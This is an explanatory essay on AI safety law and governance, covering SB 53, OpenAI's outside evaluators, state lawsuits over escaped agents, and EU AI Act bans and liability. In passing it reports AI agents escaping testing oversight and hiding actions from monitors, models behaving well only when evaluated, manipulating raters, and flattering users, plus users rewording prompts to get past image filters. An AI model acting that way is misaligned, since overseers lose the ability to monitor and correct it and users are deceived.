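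Outsiders do some of the checking. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

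The claim about training is a premise about how OpenAI built its models, like the one about the refund agent. Apollo will see some of the training data and records relevant to it. The claim about internal use can be no stronger than the claim about detection, which probably needs the most evidence because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

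An earlier pilot review shows why outside access matters. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that cited these fixes would need a new test of each one, because without those tests it would be relying on OpenAI's assurance.

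No one has yet shown that safety cases make frontier AI safer, and it is unclear who could reject a bad one. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross an agreed capability threshold. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play.

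## What happens when a safety promise becomes legally binding?

Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the safeguards they want companies to demonstrate. California has started more modestly. It lets each company write its own safety promises and can fine the company for breaking them.

A legally binding promise can be useful even if it is weak evidence of what a company will do. An assessor who hears a company promise to withhold any model that fails a certain test has to judge how likely the company is to keep its word, and the record of voluntary commitments is mixed. A court enforcing the promise only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The court's ruling doesn't settle whether the model is safe, because a harmless model can fail the test and a dangerous one can pass it.

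### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

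SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a company's promise that its chatbot will never give a patient the wrong insulin dose.

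SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic.

The words "comply with" then make those choices enforceable. Suppose a company writes that two outside groups will test any model that crosses its threshold for biological risk. SB 53 does not require any outside testing. But the company breaks the law if it releases such a model after only one group has tested it, even if the model never helps anyone make a weapon.

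A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to drop a promise without telling anyone, as Zhu found companies doing. But the justification does not have to be a good one, and the company can publish it after making the change.

SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a head of safety sincerely announces that the company's monitoring catches every escape attempt, but has never looked at the test results, she is honest but probably not reasonable. She would have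 a much better defence if she had relied on careful tests that later turned out to be flawed.

This exception covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no similar exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own promise may be excused for saying it kept the promise but can still be fined for breaking it.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company just above the revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 forbids smaller ones to mislead the public about catastrophic risk but sets no fine if they do.

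### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its safety framework came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, which activated "the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution.

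The dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

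OpenAI replied that the protections are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had agreed.

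The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure the ability. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

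The second answer seems stronger. If the system card only explained what the framework had always meant, the old wording must support that reading. If it changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. A promise does little to bind a company that can decide what the promise means in the same document that announces the product.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action over the release. So nobody knows how a court would read an ambiguous framework. When a contract is unclear, courts often read it against the party that wrote it. That rule would favour the Midas Project here, but SB 53 does not mention the rule, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of two plausible readings.

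### What can California check?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy.

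Methods for checking companies' safety promises are much less developed than the practice of trusting them. *Trust but Verify* lists basic questions that California still has to answer, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort information about incidents. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

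The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much companies might not have to report to the state. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays Politico's report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the listed kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack because OpenAI revealed it.

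In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill, to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. The request is some evidence that companies don't always resist binding duties, although OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of the incidents.

The state has other ways to find out whether a company has followed its framework. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of internal risks to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This protection may be the most useful check, since an employee can know that the company skipped a test when readers of the published framework could not tell.

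The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, though recipients may be slow to answer them. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent one to OpenAI in the autumn as part of a wider inquiry into cyber incidents. In November, his office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Misleading people without meaning to

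Older laws against deceiving the public can also make a safety statement enforceable, and they apply to companies that SB 53 does not cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

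In December 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sold facial-recognition software and advertised it as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for that claim. The settlement barred such claims unless competent testing supported them. The charge did not depend on whether IntelliVision's managers believed the claim.

A Texas case three months earlier concerned safety more directly. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain in future how it calculated any such figures. By the 3/n rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors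 to support that claim with 95% confidence. Deception law can require that kind of evidence even from a company that made no promise under an AI statute.

California relied on its own version of this law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The first includes an allegation that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

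Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing one, but the state may not need to prove which happened. Under this law, California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and they do not require proof of intent to deceive. If the testing was not under constant oversight, the assurance could be unlawful either way.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled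 on the allegations.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as profits and a court order. That is far less than the $1 million in SB 53, but a consumer-law case can involve a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation.

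Other claims do depend on what a company knew. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists both deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the ten counts in a suit that Florida filed in June. To prove fraud, a state generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Because Florida pleaded both claims, it could win on deceptive trade practices even if it cannot prove fraud.

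Deception law doesn't cover many vague claims. Courts treat some boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. "Our most aligned model" might count as puffery, while "our model passed 98% of the tests in this published set" would not. A company therefore takes more legal risk by making a claim that can be checked.

### New York, Illinois and Brussels

*Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish how they manage severe risks, and it lets them write most of the standard they have to meet. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

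Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which could help with a weakness in California's approach. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began because outsiders compared two published documents. They could not have found a broken promise that left no public trace, such as a skipped test. An auditor with access to the company's records could find one, provided the company cannot drop the auditor over an unwelcome conclusion.

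The EU combines a voluntary promise with a duty that applies whether or not a provider makes that promise. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the AI Act, or they can demonstrate this another way. Signatories have to write a safety framework, as in California, but the code gives them less freedom over the contents. It names four risks that every framework must address (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and calls for measurable risk levels. According to a brief by Chan for GovAI, signatories also commit to describing how they intend their models to behave.

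Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also make a provider's safety commitments binding. Before requiring measures against a risk, it may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If it suspects that a model helps people break into hospital networks, for example, the provider might offer to block certain requests and have an outside team try to get around the block every month. The Commission can then make that offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

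Under California's SB 53, a framework becomes binding because the company has published it, and no official has to agree that it is good enough. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can refuse a vaguely worded commitment, such as one to "take appropriate steps", and keep its case open until the provider offers something definite. But the Commission might accept a weak offer because it is short of staff or wants a quick result, and the provider could then cite an official decision when people ask why nothing more happened.

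### Why nobody can enforce the White House accord

The document that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 creates no legal obligation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the signatories as Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. The document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies will voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". It includes their pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

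NPR calls the agreement nonbinding. No statute penalizes breaking it, and the signatories did not agree to let a court order them to comply. Even if a court could hear the case, the judge would have little basis for deciding what "robust" requires. A company that never hired an auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

The pledge could still acquire legal force indirectly. If a signatory falsely advertised that an independent auditor had reviewed its safety practices, the FTC or a state could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The Privacy Shield, a scheme for handling Europeans' personal data, was also voluntary for American companies, but the FTC acted against those that falsely claimed to take part or to follow its rules.

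A company could also put the auditor pledge into its California framework. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The company would then have to comply with the pledge or publish a reason for removing it. That choice would be a better test of the six companies' seriousness than the signing ceremony.

### Do binding promises become vague promises?

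If a company can be fined for breaking a definite promise but not a vague one, its lawyers will tend to prefer the vague one. An attorney general can try to prove that a company broke the promise "We will not release a model that helps more than 1% of testers past this step", but she has almost nothing to prove if the company promised only to "apply safeguards as appropriate". On this view, SB 53 punishes the companies that promised most rather than those that promised least.

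Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, has complained about how little the law demands. He told Nolan that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to do even that. But under the law as he describes it, a company could also comply easily by choosing a plan with very little in it.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, because silence is safer. The good-faith exception reduces this incentive, and large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. But an executive who would otherwise have speculated frankly about what might go wrong could still decide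 to say less.

Some evidence suggests that companies keep their binding promises separate from their more ambitious ones. In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This may be sensible, because a legal document and a statement of aspirations have different readers, but it also means the promises the public knows best may not be the ones the state can enforce.

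Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the objection, but the company blamed competition, which would have existed without the law. The law also can't explain all the vagueness in companies' policies, since Stelling and colleagues had already found vagueness in most of them in 2025. Nobody has yet compared policies from before and after these laws in a way that separates the laws' effect from that of competition.

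California's small fines also weaken the objection. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a definite promise faces an expected fine of at most $100,000. That is hardly a reason to rewrite a framework, although a public lawsuit could hurt the company much more by damaging its reputation. If legislators raise the fines to deter violations, they will also give companies more reason to be vague, and will need to do more to prevent vague wording.

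The law could set minimum contents for safety promises. The ten topics in SB 53 are a start, but a company can cover a topic without committing to anything. For each threshold, the law could require companies to specify a test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. The EU code partly does this by requiring measurable risk levels. However, legislators may choose a test that goes out of date within a year, and companies could then meet the legal minimum while neglecting a newer danger.

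An outside audit would help only if the auditor may criticise the promise as well as check whether the company kept it. A company that promised "appropriate" testing will pass almost any audit of compliance. Vagueness mostly isn't embarrassing now, but it would be if the auditor also had to list every commitment too unclear to check, and the published list included, for example, 14 of a company's 40 commitments.

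Companies would also have less reason to make vague promises if vagueness did not protect them from other kinds of legal claims. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI concerns the danger that the company's testing allegedly created, and does not depend on any promise. A company exposed to claims like that cannot protect itself from lawsuits just by removing commitments from its safety framework.

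California could also require a company to publish any weakening of a safety promise 30 days before it takes effect, and to apply the old version to any model released in the meantime. At present, a company has up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. The new rule would stop companies from loosening a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and the state would not have to write any technical standards. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for changes that make a promise stricter.

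## Does a good intention excuse a harmful result?

A company can keep every safety promise it has published and still supply a system that hurts someone. If it says it never meant any harm, that will often be true. How much this helps the company depends on whether an authority is considering banning the system, ordering compensation for the victim, or imposing a fine.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

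Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that flatters a customer into buying a more expensive phone case probably does too little damage to fall under the ban.

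The words "or the effect" mean that a provider can breach the ban without intending to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a well-being chatbot built to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise hard without resting or drinking water, which could cause a heart attack. It falls under the ban if the provider has not taken appropriate steps to prevent this.

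"Purposefully" is harder to reconcile with that result, since accidents have no purpose. The Commission takes the word to describe the technique, not its builder's state of mind. On this reading, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or "objectively" aims to do so. The provider doesn't have to want to hurt anyone, and no human has to have planned the manipulation. A model may learn to manipulate people from training data that contains many examples, or because manipulating its human raters earns better scores during training.

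The Commission accepts that the objective may be the system's own. It separates this objective from the intended purpose, because a company that builds manipulation into a shopping assistant is unlikely to mention it in the instructions. The declared purpose therefore does little to protect a provider here, although it matters a great deal in classifying a system as high-risk.

A provider could challenge this reading because "purposefully" seems to add nothing to the ban if a harmful effect is always enough, and courts usually assume that legislators chose each word for a reason. The Commission itself wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. But its reading still gives the word some effect, because manipulation that is merely incidental to what the system does is not purposeful if the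 provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so providers can still make the argument.

The Commission treats false statements in much the same way. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may escape the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys it for sensitive settings such as health or elections. By contrast, the Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its bad behaviour until the test is over. Such a system may fall under the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely.

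The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew shows how the test might work. OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that it only wanted a more intuitive personality. But an authority would have had to show that the flattery appreciably impaired people's decisions and made significant harm likely, which is hard to prove about a model that was available for a few days. OpenAI could have pointed to the quick withdrawal, but it would have had to explain why none of its tests before release checked for flattery.

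In cases like these, the argument is mostly about how careful the provider was. An authority would ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The provider is not responsible for causes outside the system that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a bereavement that makes a user depressed.

The designers' aim still matters under a neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. If a system disadvantages poor people only because its training data were biased, the Commission does not automatically treat it as exploiting them, since nobody designed it to target them. This fits awkwardly with the ban on manipulation, which can apply to behaviour a system merely learned from data. One possible justification is that a manipulative system uses a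 person's weakness, whereas a biased one may only make more mistakes about some people than about others.

### The ban that followed Grok

When users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs around New Year 2026, none of the bans in Article 5 clearly applied. The ban on manipulation protects people whose decisions a system distorts, but most of the people in these pictures had made no decision and may never have used Grok. In January, X restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Musk wrote that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the law of any given country. Later that month, the Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act.

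The Commission also reviews the AI Act's list of bans every year. The 2026 review identified a potential gap concerning systems that generate intimate content without consent, according to a Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). The EU filled the gap with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, which added two bans to Article 5. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

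Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, videos or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. This ban applies regardless of consent, but it exempts people with a legal right to make the material, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

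Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaches either ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also does so by supplying a system without adequate safeguards if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

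A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. If an advertising agency asks for a picture of a well-known swimmer at the beach and the system returns a nude, the agency has not breached the ban. The regulation therefore excuses a deployer who makes such material by mistake, but it does not excuse a provider who neglects to prevent it, even if the provider meant no harm. This seems fair, because the provider can add a filter that covers every request, while the agency could hardly have prevented one strange result. A private person who uses a system at home to turn a neighbour's photograph into a nude is not a "deployer" under the AI Act, so victims and prosecutors would have to rely on other laws.

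### Three image generators

Suppose a company advertises an app that "removes the clothes from any photo". Producing these images is the app's intended purpose, so an authority does not need to consider its safeguards. The company's terms may require customers to upload only pictures of themselves, but "any photo" contradicts this. A company that really wanted to serve consenting adults would need to reliably obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A tick-box for the customer would probably not be enough, because the customer may lie.

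A second company sells a general image generator. Its terms forbid using it to undress people, but it has no filters and the company has not trained the model to refuse. The intended purpose is probably innocent. A clear and consistent exclusion might be enough to keep the generator from being classed as high-risk, but it is not enough here, because the second part of the test depends on whether the misuse is foreseeable and the images are reproducible. After Grok, no provider can plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable, and if ordinary prompts keep producing the images, they are reproducible too.

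The disclaimer has some value, since the regulation's recitals include "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards. But the recitals treat measures as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and a sentence in terms of service that few customers read meets neither condition.

A third company has trained its model to refuse, filters both prompts and finished images, and lets people report abuse. One user finds a wording that gets past these safeguards and obtains a nude picture of a colleague. The picture alone does not prove a breach. Under the recitals, safeguards are acceptable if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material, but they must take foreseeable tricks into account. If the filter blocked "naked" but allowed "wearing a transparent dress", it may never have been adequate.

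The third company's position also depends on what it does next. If the company learns of the wording but leaves it working for a month while other users copy it, the company starts to resemble the second one. The case would be different if the user had downloaded the model and retrained it to stop refusing, which is probably a "significant technical modification". Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable also depends on how a company released its model, and a company cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

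The regulation doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. If users make 100,000 attempts a day and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, the system still produces 100 pictures a day. A victim could reasonably call those safeguards unreliable, even if the provider pointed to a thousandfold reduction. A numerical threshold would give providers more certainty, but it would also permit some number of victims. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

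Grok seems to fall between the second and third companies. Its provider has added filters rather than relying only on its terms, but Reuters's reporters and Virginia's investigators got past them without technical modification. An authority applying the new ban would have to test Grok as it has been since 2 December. The pictures from January can show that the misuse was foreseeable, but they came too early to breach the ban.

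### Who pays for the injury?

A ban does not compensate the people an AI system has harmed, but according to the European Commission's guidelines, the company may also be liable for that harm under other EU or national laws. The main question in those laws is whether the victim must prove that the company was at fault.

If a chatbot told a woman with diabetes to take ten times her insulin dose, negligence, the usual rule for accidents, would require her to show that its provider had taken less care than a reasonable company would. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in 1947: a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a €50,000 check would have removed a 1% chance of €20 million in injuries, the expected loss was €200,000, so leaving out the check was negligent.

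A provider's good intentions do not excuse harm caused by carelessness. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyer argued that he should not have to pay if he had honestly used his best judgement, however poor. The court instead held him to the standard of a prudent man. An AI company with good intentions and careless engineers would be in much the same position.

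Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The woman would have to prove only that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court considers the product's presentation and instructions, but also its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider of a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health could therefore lose in court even if every page carried the words "not medical advice".

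A patient could find it very hard to prove a defect in a language model, so the directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the patient's claim. The company also remains responsible for defects introduced by its updates, which would matter for a model that changes as often as GPT-4o did.

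Under the directive, a company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Showing that its own engineers missed the defect would not be enough.

The directive is also limited to death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss of private data. A woman whose picture Grok edited to make her appear undressed could claim under it if she developed a diagnosable illness as a result, but not for the humiliation or invasion of privacy alone. She would have to claim for those under national law, which may require her to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but later withdrew it.

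### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin give a more general argument for ignoring intent. Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm knew or wanted. Ayres and Balkin think that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If the law still required intent, a company could avoid liability by giving a program a job that a person used to do.

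In American defamation law, for example, a senator who sues over a false accusation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On Ayres and Balkin's view, a chatbot that falsely accuses the senator of bribery cannot have that state of mind, and its developers have probably never thought about the senator.

They propose objective standards instead. The law could treat a program as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require the people and companies behind the program to take reasonable care. In some areas it could impose strict liability. They hold that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI program.

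A Georgia court's decision in May 2025 shows what can happen when liability depends on a provider's state of mind. ChatGPT had made up an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters and repeated it to a journalist. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. The judge found no evidence of negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, and gave weight to its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. An objective standard might not have changed the result, since negligence is already an objective standard and the journalist had not believed the story. But any public figure would find it very difficult to prove that a chatbot's provider acted with actual malice.

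Ayres and Balkin's argument is about the program's intentions, but people at the company that supplies it have intentions too. Those can be decisive, for example if a manager orders engineers to remove a filter because shocking pictures attract customers. The argument is strongest when nobody at the company had any view about the harmful output, which is probably the usual case with a model that answers millions of different questions. If liability depended on intent, the senator would then have nobody to sue, because neither the program nor anyone at the company would have intended the harm.

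### Could liability without fault keep good products away?

Negligence and strict liability are both objective standards, but the choice between them matters greatly to a careful company. Suppose a free medical chatbot brings its users €8 million a year in better health and earns its provider €2 million, but causes €4 million of injuries even with every reasonable precaution. Society as a whole is €6 million better off with the chatbot. Under negligence, the careful provider pays nothing for the injuries and keeps the chatbot running. Under strict liability, it would pay for every injury, lose €2 million a year, and probably withdraw the chatbot unless it could charge users for some of the benefit.

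A negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake. If the same chatbot brought its users only €1 million, its total benefit would be €3 million, including the provider's €2 million, but its injuries would still cost €4 million. The provider would keep earning money from a product that did more harm than good, and the injured patients would bear the cost.

In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects led several manufacturers of childhood vaccines to leave the American market, and doctors faced shortages. In 1986 Congress limited injured children's right to sue manufacturers and created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates them without requiring proof of fault. Lawmakers could do something similar for medical chatbots, although it is usually much easier to say what a vaccine contains than why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

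The wider evidence is mixed. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation in American manufacturing, and only very high costs with less. One plausible explanation is that companies facing some liability invest in safer designs. Their data came from factories, so the finding is only weak evidence about software that a company updates every few weeks.

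The EU's directive reduces the danger of deterrence because the victim still has to prove a defect. If a chatbot is as safe as people are entitled to expect, its provider does not have to pay for every injury that follows from its use, so it would owe less than the €4 million in the example. The directive therefore seems a reasonable compromise for physical injuries, but it would be much less adequate for a catastrophe. A company with €1 billion in assets cannot pay for €50 billion of damage, and it has little financial reason to treat that risk differently from a risk of €2 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

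### Intent and the size of a fine

The AI Act gives intent a more explicit role in fines. A company that breaches one of the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, the authority considers the "intentional or negligent character of the infringement" under Article 99(7), along with factors such as the damage, the company's precautions and its efforts to help the victims.

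Intent is therefore one factor among several, and the Act does not set a lower fine for good faith. An authority could fine a company heavily for carelessly leaving its image generator unfiltered, and more heavily if managers had removed the filter to win customers.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". It could not fine a provider that failed to report a serious incident because of an error that no reasonable company would have caught. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider has made under the code of practice or in a dialogue with the Commission. This is one of the few places where the Act expressly makes a provider's promises relevant to its punishment.

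Both articles could apply to Grok. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a provider has built on its own general-purpose model and of systems that are part of a very large online platform. Grok on X is both. If the AI Office found that Grok breached the ban on sexual images, it would set the fine under Article 99. If the complaint was that xAI had failed to assess the underlying model's systemic risks, the Commission would have to meet the condition in Article 101.

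The difference may prove smaller than the wording suggests. The EU's data protection law also lists the intentional or negligent character of an infringement as a factor in fines. In December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may fine a company under that law only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court could read Article 99 of the AI Act the same way. Few companies would benefit, because the Court also held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law.

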